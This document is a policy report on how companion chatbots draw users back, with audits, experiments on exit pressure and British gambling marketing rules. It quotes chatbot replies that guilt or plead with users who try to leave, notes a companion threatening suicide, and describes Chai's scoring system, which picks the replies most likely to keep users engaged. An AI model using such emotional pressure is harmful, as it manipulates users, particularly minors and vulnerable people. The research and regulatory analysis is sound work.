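# Regulating how companion chatbots draw users back: lessons from gambling and dark-pattern rules

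## How do companion chatbots try to bring users back?

A companion chatbot is an AI system that converses in a human-like way and is designed to sustain a relationship with the user over many sessions. Replika, Character.AI, Talkie and Nomi are well-known examples. In some apps the user creates a single friend or romantic partner, while others offer a catalogue of characters, many made by other users.

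Companies that run companion chatbots depend on users coming back. Many of them send messages to absent users, give small rewards for daily visits, or have the chatbot express sadness when a user says goodbye. Gambling regulators and consumer authorities have restricted similar tactics for years, and since 2025 lawmakers have begun to write rules for companion chatbots too. How much of that earlier experience applies to chatbots depends on whether a tactic brings users back, whether it harms them, and whether restricting it reduces the harm. Evidence on one of these questions does not settle the others.

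### Who uses them

People also confide in chatbots that aren't sold as companions, which makes the category hard to define. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) describes this problem in a Chinese draft regulation. The draft covers products that simulate human personality and "engage in emotional interaction with humans", which could include nearly every public chatbot. Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who helps draft Chinese technical standards, proposed a test based on behaviour instead. An exchange would count as emotional if at least two of three conditions hold: the system actively recognises the user's emotions, the results affect its output, and it answers in a structured empathetic style. Under that test, the same app could count as a companion in one exchange but not in another. The definition above depends on design, so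 it covers a general chatbot only if its maker builds it to keep up a relationship.

*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. In the survey, 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but Gallup's researchers could not tell whether lonely people turn to AI, whether AI changes their social lives, or whether something else explains both.

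The best recent figures for younger children are American. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) presents a Common Sense Media survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17. In the survey, 36% of 9-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion, although the most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. Nearly half of teenagers used AI in their free time at least weekly. The survey counts chatbots and companions together, so its totals include children who ask ChatGPT factual questions. Only 11% of the teenage users enjoyed AI "a lot", which may suggest that most see it more as a tool than a friend.

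In a 2025 Common Sense survey of 1,060 American teenagers aged 13 to 17, 72% had tried AI companions, and 33% used them for social purposes such as friendship, emotional support or romantic role-play (cited in Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026, *Playing Games with My Heart*). The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University found that 27% of American adult internet users have social interactions with AI.

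Some operators (companies that offer a companion chatbot or gambling service) have blocked minors from using part of the product. A minor is a person under 18, unless a particular law sets another age. Character.AI stopped letting minors have open-ended conversations with its characters on 25 November 2025, according to the guide to the app from eSafety, Australia's online-safety regulator.

### Why return visits are worth money

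Companion apps make money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, all of which bring in more when users stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) report that many of these apps have sessions as long as those of games, yet lose a large share of their users over time. Growing competition probably makes it harder to keep them. Rauh and colleagues cite a count of 16 active companion apps in 2022 and 337 by July 2025.

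The incentive to bring users back depends a little on how the app makes money. An app funded by advertising earns more each time a user returns. HiWaifu, an app built around anime characters, plays a full-screen video advert every time the user opens a chat. Subscribers pay whether or not they open the app, so their daily use matters mainly because people who stop using it will eventually notice the charge and cancel. Most large operators combine advertising and subscriptions. MiniMax, the Chinese company behind Talkie, named subscriptions, in-app purchases and online marketing among its sources of income in its Hong Kong listing document, though this covered the whole company, not just Talkie.

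Character.AI links advertising to repeat visits. On Google Play's *Character AI* page, the company told a user who had complained about adverts that the service is expensive to run and that ads help keep it free. Users can skip adverts by spending Charms, a virtual currency earned through daily tasks, according to Vodafone's guide to the app. This gives users who don't want to pay a reason to return each day.

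### Four tactics

A re-engagement tactic is any design feature or message meant to bring a user back, or to keep one who is about to leave. Some of these tactics are also dark patterns, meaning interface designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make. A birthday greeting from an app would hardly count as a dark pattern, but other cases require judgement, even from researchers. Rauh and colleagues disagreed among themselves over whether certain rewards and adverts were dark patterns.

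Their audit is the most useful catalogue of what the apps contain. In November 2025 the team, based at Trinity College Dublin, tested five popular companion apps (Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi) on factory-reset phones, following a fixed script of signing up, exploring, paying and cancelling. They also left each app alone for 4 and then 25 hours to see what it would send. The audit is therefore a good record of a new user's first days, but it says little about what happens months later.

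**Win-back messages** are notifications, emails or texts sent to bring back someone who is away from the service. All five apps nudged users towards regular visits, some with expressions of worry after an absence or with unprompted notifications. Linky was the most extreme, sending dozens of notifications a day, most of them sexually suggestive. To turn them off, users had to find at least four settings on two screens. Linky and Paradot also gave users in-app currency for enabling notifications.

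**Streaks and daily bonuses** reward regular use. A streak counts consecutive days of use and resets when the user misses a day, so it motivates users to return to avoid losing it. Daily Friend, a small wellness companion, advertises a streak that counts each day with a "meaningful conversation" and presents it as a way to build healthy habits. A daily bonus is milder, since a user who misses a day loses only that day's bonus. Replika, Linky and Paradot all gave in-app currency for the first visit of the day. Linky put the bonus on its subscription screen, so users had to go past the price list to collect it.

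**Variable rewards** arrive after an unpredictable number of actions or at an unpredictable time. Companion apps offer them through "gacha", a random draw named after Japanese capsule-toy machines. In Linky, users spend in-app currency to draw cards of varying rarity, and the app's game centre also has slot-machine games. Talkie sells a similar draw for companion "cards", according to KrASIA's *Talkie's global traction puts MiniMax in AI's top tier but risks loom*. If an app gives users currency for visiting daily and lets them spend it on draws, they have a further reason to return each day.

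**Exit pressure** is a reply or screen meant to delay or prevent a user from leaving. When the Dublin researchers wrote that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app, Nomi's reply included "Wait, please don't go! I value our friendship and would miss you deeply". This reply also uses **simulated longing**, which is chatbot output that presents the system as missing the user, needing them or being hurt by their absence. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. HiWaifu applies exit pressure without expressing any feeling when it shows a pop-up with similar characters whenever the user closes a chat. Another example, which De Freitas and colleagues took from their audit of farewell replies, appeals to curiosity: "before you go, I want to say one more thing". Simulated longing can also appear in a win-back message, sent after the user has left.

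The tactics companion chatbots use to bring users back predate large language models. *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) traces them to the Tamagotchi, a 1996 toy whose digital creature died if its owner neglected it. Unlike a Tamagotchi, a chatbot can write a reply tailored to the user who is leaving.

### Where a tactic comes from

Some tactics are messages the operator schedules. An employee sets a rule, such as sending a notification after 72 hours of silence, and usually provides a template. Others are interface features, such as streak counters, daily bonuses, card draws, and pop-ups on closing. Company staff chose both kinds of tactic and can find and remove them. A third kind appears in the sentences the model generates, which don't exist until a user sends a message.

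Outsiders often cannot tell whether a feature comes from the interface or the model's output. Rauh and colleagues recorded 171 instances of human-like design in the five apps. They attributed 67 to the interface and 84 to model output, and could not assign the other 20. Features also commonly combine the two. Replika keeps a "diary" of what the character supposedly did and thought while the user was away, which is part of the interface even if the model writes the entries. Similarly, the operator may schedule a notification and the model may write its text.

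Responsibility is hardest to assign when a chatbot generates its own sentences, because it can produce a guilt-laden goodbye that nobody wrote or requested. The clearest public account of how this happens comes from an operator, Chai Research. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that the company tested on its own companion app.

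1. The company collected 50 million partial conversations, each ending in a chatbot reply, with a record of what the user did next.
2. It labelled each reply automatically. In the simplest version a reply was engaging (y = 1) if the user sent another message and unengaging (y = 0) if the conversation stopped there.
3. It trained a second, smaller model to estimate P(y = 1 | the reply, the conversation so far), the probability that a given reply would keep the user going.
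4. In live use the chatbot produced several candidate replies, normally four, and the user saw only the one with the highest estimate.

Chai then compared groups of at least 10,000 new users over thirty days. A scoring model that predicted whether the conversation would continue raised the share of users still active on day 30 by 12%, relative to the same chatbot without scoring. A model that also predicted whether the user would ask for a different reply raised it by 30%. The first model produced longer conversations but the second brought more people back, so keeping users talking and getting them to return are slightly different goals.

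Under the simplest labelling, a reply to a goodbye scores one if it provokes another message, even an irritated one, and zero if it graciously lets the user go. This should push the scoring model towards clingy replies, although that is an inference from Irvine and colleagues' method, since they did not study farewells. The scoring model only chooses among candidates, so the chatbot must first generate the clingy ones. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points to the novels and other human writing in training data, which contain plenty of manipulation for a model to imitate. Chai had fine-tuned its chatbot on novels and literature because ordinary conversational data made it bland.

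It is uncertain how far engagement training explains the replies in today's apps. Chai's experiment covered one company and used a small model from an earlier generation. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) observes that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people towards serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to optimise for user feedback. This suggests a link, but the cases are few, and the paper claims only that engagement training could have produced the behaviour. An operator might also get the same replies by instructing the model to be needy or by letting it imitate fiction, and users could not tell the difference.

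### An example case

A fictional 15-year-old has talked to the same character most evenings for six weeks, then stops using the app for three days. On the third evening, the app sends a push notification that the character "has been waiting for you". The grace period for missed days ends at midnight, and the teenager will lose a 41-day streak if they don't return by then. When they open the app, it shows a mystery gift that they have to tap to see what's inside. They chat for ten minutes, then type that they have to sleep. The character replies, "Already? I was alone for three days. I thought you'd forgotten me."

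A 15-year-old might get a notification from a companion chatbot, open the app to a streak and a gift, and receive one last reply when they try to leave. The operator scheduled the notification, and the streak and gift are parts of the interface. The model generated the reply, which may not appear in any of the company's files. The 15-year-old has spent no money, but they came back on a day when they otherwise might not have, and stayed after they wanted to leave.

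### Gambling licences and consumer law

A gambling licence is the state's permission to offer gambling. Where a licence is compulsory, taking bets without one is illegal. Licences come with conditions, which can cover details such as whom the operator may send marketing to, and the regulator can fine a licence holder or withdraw the licence. Self-exclusion is especially relevant to win-back messages. It is a gambler's formal request that operators bar them from gambling and from gambling marketing for a set period.

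Consumer-protection law already applies to companion-chatbot operators, as it does to almost any business that deals with the public, and it requires no permission in advance. By contrast, the conditions of a gambling licence bind only companies that need one. Consumer-protection law bans unfair, misleading or aggressive practices in broad terms, so an authority or a court often has to decide afterwards whether a particular design went too far.

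## What is known about the effects on users?

Most of the direct evidence on re-engagement tactics concerns exit pressure. De Freitas and colleagues counted how often people say goodbye to chatbots, recorded how companion apps reply, and then tested those replies on paid participants. Evidence of harm comes mostly from other studies, which follow chatbot users for weeks or months and rarely examine any particular tactic.

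### How apps reply to a goodbye

A chatbot can use conversation to pressure users to stay only if they say they are leaving rather than just closing the app. De Freitas and colleagues searched three sets of conversations for 60 common farewells, including "gtg" and "ttyl". They found at least one in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, a chatbot that dates from 2008. They also found farewells in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a wellness companion, and 11.8% of 2,198 conversations from their earlier experiment on loneliness. Longer conversations were more likely to contain a farewell, and more than half of the longest ones did. This may be partly because a longer conversation has more chances to match one of the 60 phrases. Still, an app's most engaged users probably see its farewell replies most often.

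The team then audited six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two coders read 200 replies from each app and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. PolyBuzz used at least one tactic in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish, a public benefit corporation that sold no premium add-ons at the time, used none. The contrast fits the idea that commercial incentives matter, though a single app can't establish it. Chai's low score is surprising if its engagement scoring favours clingy goodbyes.

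The paper's overall figure fell from 43% across six apps in the August 2025 version to 37.4% in the October version (374 of the 1,000 replies from the five apps other than Flourish). Leaving out Flourish doesn't explain the drop, because Flourish scored zero and removing it raises the average. With Flourish included, the October figure would be 31%. So either the counts or the method of averaging them must have changed. The closing discussion in the October version still says "nearly half", probably a leftover from the earlier figure. The 37.4% figure is the better one to use because readers can recalculate it from the results for each app.

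A simulated newcomer who leaves after four exchanges is very different from someone in a relationship of several months. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who were or had been in romantic relationships with AI companions while aged 18 to 25. Thirteen also shared parts of their chat histories. The companions coaxed users into further conversation and claimed to need their care, and one threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. The study shows that exit pressure also occurs in established relationships, where it can be far more extreme than a clingy goodbye. It can't show how common such behaviour is, because Chen and Hiniker recruited partly by contacting people who had posted about their experiences online.

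### Does exit pressure keep people talking?

In the main experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion the researchers had built on GPT-4. A pop-up then told them that their required time was over and asked them to pick one of three farewell messages. Jessie answered with a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. Participants could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

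The table shows how common each tactic was among the manipulative replies in the audit and what participants did after seeing it in the experiment. The audit percentages add up to more than 100% because some replies combined tactics.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies | Average time stayed | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
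| Fear of missing out | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 15.5% | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
| Physical or coercive restraint | "No, you're not going" | 13.4% | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Pressure to respond | "You're just going to leave?" | 19.8% | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21.1% | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
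| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on regardless | 3.2% | Not tested | Not tested |

All five tactics tested in the experiment kept people chatting longer than the neutral goodbye did. Harvard Gazette's *I exist solely for you, remember?* (2025) says all six tactics had this effect, but the experiment did not test the sixth.

The paper's best-known result is that activity after the goodbye rose by up to 14 times. That figure compares the number of messages people sent after the "one more thing" reply with the number they sent after the neutral one. People who got the neutral reply sent 0.23 further messages on average, so at least three-quarters of them sent none. Those who got the "one more thing" reply sent 3.60. The increase of 3.37 messages is between 14 and 15 times the baseline, and the multiple is so large because the baseline is close to zero. The most effective tactic kept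 people for about 80 extra seconds.

The reply that simulated longing, "I exist solely for you, remember?", was the least effective. It added only 26 seconds, even though replies of this type made up a fifth of the manipulative replies in the audit.

The researchers asked participants afterwards how angry, curious, guilty or entertained Jessie's reply had made them feel. To find out why people stayed, they then used mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of an effect occurs through an intermediate factor. Curiosity helped to explain why people stayed after "one more thing". Anger helped to explain the extra messages and words for all five tactics, but not the extra time, which suggests that annoyed participants sent a quick reply and left. Guilt and enjoyment did not help to explain the effects. A second experiment, with 1,160 adults, had consistent results. The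 "one more thing" reply raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, while enjoyment was around 57 with or without it. The reply worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen.

Politeness seems to have mattered too, though the questionnaire didn't ask about it. The researchers read 250 conversations in which a participant had written back after a manipulative reply. In three-quarters of them the participant repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43% they were polite about it. When the chatbot Jessie said it was afraid of being left alone, one participant reassured it: "You have been more than enough".

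The conditions were artificial. Participants said goodbye because a pop-up prompted them to, so they may have had no pressing reason to go. They had also known Jessie for at most 15 minutes, which could be why guilt had no measurable effect. In a review of the field, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) argues that a chatbot's simulated distress draws on people's urge to look after others. On this view, a user who leaves gives up a source of comfort and also abandons something that appears to need them. If he is right, guilt-inducing replies to a goodbye should keep attached users in the chat longer than new users. This prediction still needs to be tested, and it could be wrong, because long-standing users may have learned to ignore the pleading.

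### What it costs the company

Users who resent these tactics might leave for good, which would give operators their own reasons to stop. In a third experiment, De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 adults a short exchange from a fictional app and asked whether they would consider giving the app up. On a 100-point scale, willingness to leave was 46 after a neutral goodbye, 74 after a reply in which the chatbot grabs the user's arm, 70 after "I exist solely for you", and 60 after pressure to respond. The arm-grabbing and "I exist solely for you" replies also made readers more inclined to say that the company deserved to be sued.

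"One more thing" scored 43, no different from the neutral goodbye. So the tactic that kept people longest did the company no measurable damage. Readers rated it as more manipulative than the neutral goodbye, but this didn't make them want to quit or warn others. De Freitas told Karpas that people are not very good at detecting this kind of manipulation. According to a 2026 summary of the research in *The Prompt*, an HBS AI Institute webinar series, curiosity is less likely to make people stay if they perceive manipulative intent.

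If real users react as these readers did, competition will push operators away from crude pleading but not from subtler tactics. But the readers were judging an imaginary app from a single exchange, and people often keep using services that they say they would leave. According to the paper's abstract, the experiments had 3,300 participants, but the three samples add up to 3,458. About a third of those people read an exchange instead of chatting.

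### Do users come back later?

Far fewer studies have measured whether users return on a later day.

*Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) gives rare figures on messages that a companion sends unprompted. Participants answered 96 of 428 such messages (22.4%) within an hour, compared with 72.6% of the companion's ordinary replies. The comparison is hardly fair, because an ordinary reply reaches someone who has just written. To know whether win-back messages work, researchers would need a second group that received none, to see how many people would have opened the app anyway.

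In a randomized trial, most people who were given a companion chatbot did not report returning to it after the study ended. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, had one group chat with a companion every day for three weeks while another played word games. Four weeks after the study ended, 14 of 65 people in the chatbot group (22%) reported having used the chatbot again, and only six were still using it. In the other group, 40 of 65 (62%) had gone back to the word games. This suggests that not everyone who tries a companion chatbot forms a lasting habit. However, the study assigned the chatbot to its participants, and people who seek one out may be more susceptible.

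Chai's thirty-day experiment followed people who had chosen the app themselves. But its engagement scoring changed the replies throughout each conversation, so the experiment can't show how much a goodbye or a notification contributed to their return.

In the chat logs from real users analyzed in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), conversations continued for more than twice as long, on average, after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. It is unclear whether such messages prolong conversations or whether users who are already absorbed are more likely both to express romantic interest and to keep chatting.

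### Loneliness and well-being

Companion chatbots can make people feel less lonely for a while. De Freitas's review summarises experiments by his own group in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube videos. People who talked to one daily for a week kept getting relief, but the effect didn't build up from one session to the next.

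The review also covers a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 of whom volunteered that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. The survey can't show what would have happened without the app. Even so, a rule that made such apps less available or less warm could take something valuable from a few very vulnerable people.

Whether researchers find a lasting benefit depends on what they compare the chatbot with. In a six-week trial by Cachia and colleagues (2026), also included in De Freitas's review, college students who used a wellness companion became less lonely and reported better well-being than students who got nothing. Some of that improvement could come from having any pleasant daily activity. Guingrich and Graziano accounted for this by having their comparison group play word games, and they found that the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. In a 2026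 experiment by Li and colleagues, texting a randomly assigned person every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot did, although the human pairs had first met briefly face to face.

MIT and OpenAI ran the largest trial involving a chatbot operator, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversation. On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the month but also socialised slightly less. Every group used ChatGPT, so holidays or the season could account for both changes.

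Within the trial, people who chatted for longer each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for where each person had started. But the researchers didn't assign the amount of use beyond a daily minimum, and participants whose month was going badly may have talked to ChatGPT more. News coverage still tends to treat the result as evidence that heavy use causes loneliness. Most participants stayed close to the daily minimum, and average use was 5.3 minutes a day, far less than the hours that some companion users report.

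Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, took the opposite approach and paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants. They randomly assigned some to stop for two weeks and the rest for one day, and blocked more than thirty assistants to enforce this. The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group, by a tenth of a standard deviation, and saw other people in person more often. Two weeks after the ban ended, the gap in loneliness remained among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey. General well-being and emotional state did not change.

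These were not companion users, and 84% of them used ChatGPT most often for productivity. Some said that during the ban they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally ask the chatbot. This suggests that a chatbot can displace human contact without simulating affection. If so, banning manipulative tactics would address only part of the problem.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026), the longest follow-up of companion users covered here, is an observational study that surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted less interaction with other people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. The researchers corrected statistically for the nearly two-thirds who dropped out. They could not randomise who kept using the app, and some people may have turned to it because their friendships were already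 fading.

### Dependence and wanting to continue

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing how a design choice affects users over time. The team, mostly from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, varied how strongly one model, Llama-3.1-70B, sought a relationship with the user.

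They did this with a steering vector v, a list of numbers that represents a type of behaviour inside the model. Here the behaviour included humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of personal investment in the user. As the model processes text, its internal activations h at one layer become h + λv, where λ controls the direction and strength of the effect. The model is warm and personal at λ = 1, normal at λ = 0, and cold and formal at λ = −1. Unlike a written instruction to be friendly, the vector is very hard to override by asking the model to behave differently.

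The main trial enrolled 2,028 British adults. Each got one of five doses (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1) and talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The team also randomised whether people discussed emotional matters or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions a month later.

The study uses a distinction from addiction research between liking something and wanting it. In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. As a measure of wanting, participants rated each week how sad they were that their conversations had finished. This sadness averaged 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions and grew faster over the month,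 so the gap in wanting widened. At the end, people who had talked to those versions also rated themselves about 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in the future.

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a warmth level of λ = 0.5, and the warmest version put people off. The team estimated that the typical model released in 2025 behaved like λ = 0.28. A rule aimed only at effusively affectionate chatbots might therefore miss the designs that people get most attached to.

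Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by how their ratings changed. About 23% came to want the AI more while liking it less, which the team treats as a sign of dependency forming. One additional person showed this pattern for every 23 who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, and for every 11 when the conversations were also about emotional matters. These are trends in questionnaire answers, not clinical diagnoses. Much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants knew they were about to lose access.

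The month of conversations did not clearly help or harm people's mental health. Relationship-seeking versions improved people's mood a little after each conversation, but this effect shrank over time, and final scores for emotional and social health were about the same as for people who used the cold versions. People who had discussed emotional matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed policy.

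A trial by Fang and colleagues seems to conflict with this. People who used the engaging voice were less dependent on the chatbot than people who used text, once the analysis held daily use constant. That adjustment may hide part of the effect, because the engaging voice led people to talk for longer, 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for text. The two trials also tested different features, an expressive voice in this one and a chatbot's claims of feelings and a shared history in the other.

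Neither trial could show whether users would have come back on their own. Kirk's team paid people for their sessions, with bonuses for completing each week, and Fang's told participants to chat every day. Nor did either isolate a single re-engagement tactic. The steering vector changed humour, warmth and simulated emotion all at once, and neither team tested streaks, win-back messages or farewells designed to stop people leaving. (At the end of Kirk's trial participants could choose to say goodbye to the AI, and 44% did, but there the researchers were measuring attachment.)

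The most useful experiment for a regulator would give two groups the same companion app, remove one tactic for one group, and compare the groups' use and well-being some months later. Researchers have run a broadly similar trial on gambling marketing, but there seems to be no published equivalent for companion chatbots.

### Adolescents

Participants in the trials described so far were adults or college students. No experiment appears to have exposed minors to a re-engagement tactic and measured whether they stayed, returned or came to harm. De Freitas and colleagues list adolescents among the subjects for future research.

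The closest evidence is a study of what young people find appealing. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, showed 284 children aged 11 to 15, and a parent of each, two versions of a conversation about an everyday social problem. The chatbot spoke in the first person with affection and promises of commitment in one version, and made clear that it wasn't human and kept to information in the other. The children more often preferred the affectionate version, and rated it as more human-like, likeable, trustworthy and emotionally close, but no more helpful. It especially appealed to socially or emotionally vulnerable children, while parents were more likely than their children to choose the plain version. The children only read the conversations, so the study can't show how they would act after weeks with a chatbot of their own.

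Other evidence describes teenagers' behaviour but doesn't show what caused it. De Freitas reports that in the 2025 Common Sense survey of American teenagers, 13% used AI companions daily and a third had chosen to discuss something important or serious with one instead of a real person. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) analysed Reddit discussions relevant to teenagers and traced how a companion that is available at 2 a.m. can become the preferred source of comfort. The posts also describe harm to schoolwork and social life. People who post about overreliance are probably those who worry about it, so researchers can use these discussions to identify problems but not to estimate how common they are.

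The effects may be stronger in adolescents than in adults. De Freitas points to research suggesting that adolescents' sensitivity to social cues develops before their impulse control, which would make a chatbot's plea not to leave harder to resist. However, teenagers who grew up with streaks and notifications may be quicker to recognize such tactics. An experiment could settle this, but an ethics committee would be reluctant to let researchers test guilt-inducing messages on 13-year-olds. Better evidence is more likely to come from operators' records, or from comparing how teenagers fare before and after a tactic is withdrawn.

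## How have gambling regulators restricted win-back messages?

British gambling rules restrict win-back messages as part of direct marketing, meaning emails, texts, calls and similar messages addressed to a particular customer. The rules apply whether the customer gambled an hour ago or has been away for a month, and they get stricter as the customer's situation gets worse. An online operator needs an opt-in before it markets to anyone. It must stop marketing to a customer who shows strong signs of harm, even if that customer opted in, and it must keep all marketing away from people who have self-excluded.

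The Gambling Commission, which regulates gambling in Great Britain, sets these rules in its codes of practice. All three are "social responsibility" provisions, so an operator that breaks one breaks a condition of its licence and risks prosecution.

### Opting in by product and channel

Britain has required gambling operators since well before 2025 to get "informed and specific consent" for direct electronic marketing and to offer customers a chance to withdraw it at every contact (code 5.1.11). Since 1 May 2025, the Gambling Commission's *Direct marketing preferences*, code 5.1.12, has also required online betting, casino and bingo operators to let customers choose each product and each channel separately, with every option off by default. A customer can accept emails about betting, for example, and refuse both texts and anything about casino games.

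The separate product choices respond to research on cross-selling, which the Gambling Commission's *Summary of responses and our position* describes. Customers who took up an offer to try a new kind of gambling typically set an additional budget for it, which raised the total they were willing to lose. Some kept using the new product after the offers stopped.

Code 5.1.12 also rules out the dark pattern of using a confirmation screen to encourage customers to change the choices they have just made. If an operator adds a confirmation screen, it can only ask customers to accept or decline those choices, with one click to proceed.

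The rule is weakest for the people whom win-back messages target. The Commission first proposed that operators stop marketing to existing customers who had not set new preferences. Operators objected that opting out millions of people would cause confusion and complaints and reduce revenue, and the Commission gave way. Marketing can now continue under the old consent until the customer next logs in. Someone who agreed to marketing years ago and last logged in during 2024 has never been asked to set new preferences, and an operator can still email them to come back. Some consultation respondents suggested that operators treat long-inactive customers as lapsed and stop contacting them, but the final code does not require this.

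The Commission reasoned that customers ignore many marketing emails, so log-in is the best time to ask for their preferences. That is a good reason to ask at log-in, but it doesn't justify continuing the old marketing until customers log in.

The Commission later softened the log-in step too. Its May 2024 text prevented customers from gambling until they had confirmed their preferences. Operators complained that they might have to "deny service", and in August the Commission replaced the condition with a duty to ask. The Gambling Commission's *Update and implementation extension to upcoming SR Code* says the Commission never intended to deny anyone service, although its May response had stated that customers would need to choose "before they are allowed to gamble". The update also improved the rule by no longer requiring operators to show the new options to people who have already opted out.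 This includes people returning from self-exclusion, who might otherwise have been invited to start receiving offers again.

### Why push notifications were left out

Code 5.1.12 names phone calls, emails and texts, but not push notifications, which companion apps rely on heavily.

The Gambling Commission's draft had listed push notifications, social media messages and post as separate channels, according to the law firm Wiggin's *Should operators opt-out of the Gambling Commissions proposals on Direct Marketing?*. The Commission deliberately left them out after the consultation. It decided that a push option was unnecessary because users can already control notifications on their phones, and it thought a second setting in the gambling account might conflict with the phone setting and confuse people. It also wanted to extend the principles of the Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations,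 Britain's general rules on electronic marketing. It listed the main channels under those rules as calls, emails, texts and faxes.

These reasons aren't very convincing for a customer trying to gamble less. A phone's main notification switch silences the whole app, so someone who wants alerts about withdrawals or suspicious log-ins may have to accept casino offers too. The two settings also need not conflict if either one is enough to block a message.

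The code is not entirely clear on whether operators must offer customers a marketing option for push notifications. Its first paragraph requires options that cover "all products and channels provided by the licensee", which could include push notifications, but its second lists only three channels that the options must include. The Commission's explanation makes it fairly clear that operators don't have to offer a push option. But a customer who has refused casino marketing might have grounds to complain about a casino notification, because operators must also respect product preferences.

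The omission affects only the opt-in rule. The British rules on harm and self-exclusion refer to marketing in general and don't list channels.

### Customers who show signs of harm

Under code 3.4.3, an operator has to stop marketing to some customers even if they have opted in. The Gambling Commission's *Customer interaction guidance* (2023), in effect since 31 October 2023, explains that once an operator identifies strong indicators of harm, it must prevent both marketing and the take-up of new bonus offers. It should do this as soon as practicable, for all its products and, where relevant, for other companies in the same group. The Commission also requires automated processes for acting on these indicators. Staff must review how the automation worked in each customer's case, and the customer must be able to contest the decision.

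A bonus here usually means money or credit aimed at an individual, such as a free bet, free spins or a matched deposit. The rule covers only new offers. If a customer has already spent £25 of the £50 needed to earn a bonus, the operator has to consider whether letting them finish would be fair and responsible. Game features that apply to all customers at random are unlikely to count as bonuses. The rule doesn't cover non-monetary bonuses, but the Commission asks operators to consider whether those could increase the risk of harm.

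Operators decide what counts as a strong indicator, because the code refers to indicators "as defined within the licensee's processes". The Commission publishes guidance on setting the indicators, but operators still have a financial reason to set a high threshold, which lets them keep more people on their mailing lists. Only the operator has a full record of a customer's deposits, losses and hours of play, so it would be hard to design a rule of this kind without relying on the operator.

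### Self-exclusion and the Sky Betting penalty

The case for stopping messages is clearest when a customer has self-excluded, because they have asked for the messages to stop. Under the Gambling Commission's *Self-exclusion* provision, code 3.5.3, the operator must close the account, return any money in it and take all reasonable steps to prevent marketing from reaching the customer. The operator has two days to remove the person from its marketing databases or flag them as someone it must not contact. The only exception is blanket advertising aimed at a geographical area, where the operator doesn't knowingly include the person.

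Under the Gambling Commission's code 3.5.4, when a customer's self-exclusion period ends, operators should not send win-back messages or other marketing until the customer has asked for it or agreed to it. Customers who want to gamble again have to phone or come in person, and then wait a day. This provision is an "ordinary" code, which has less legal force than a licence condition.

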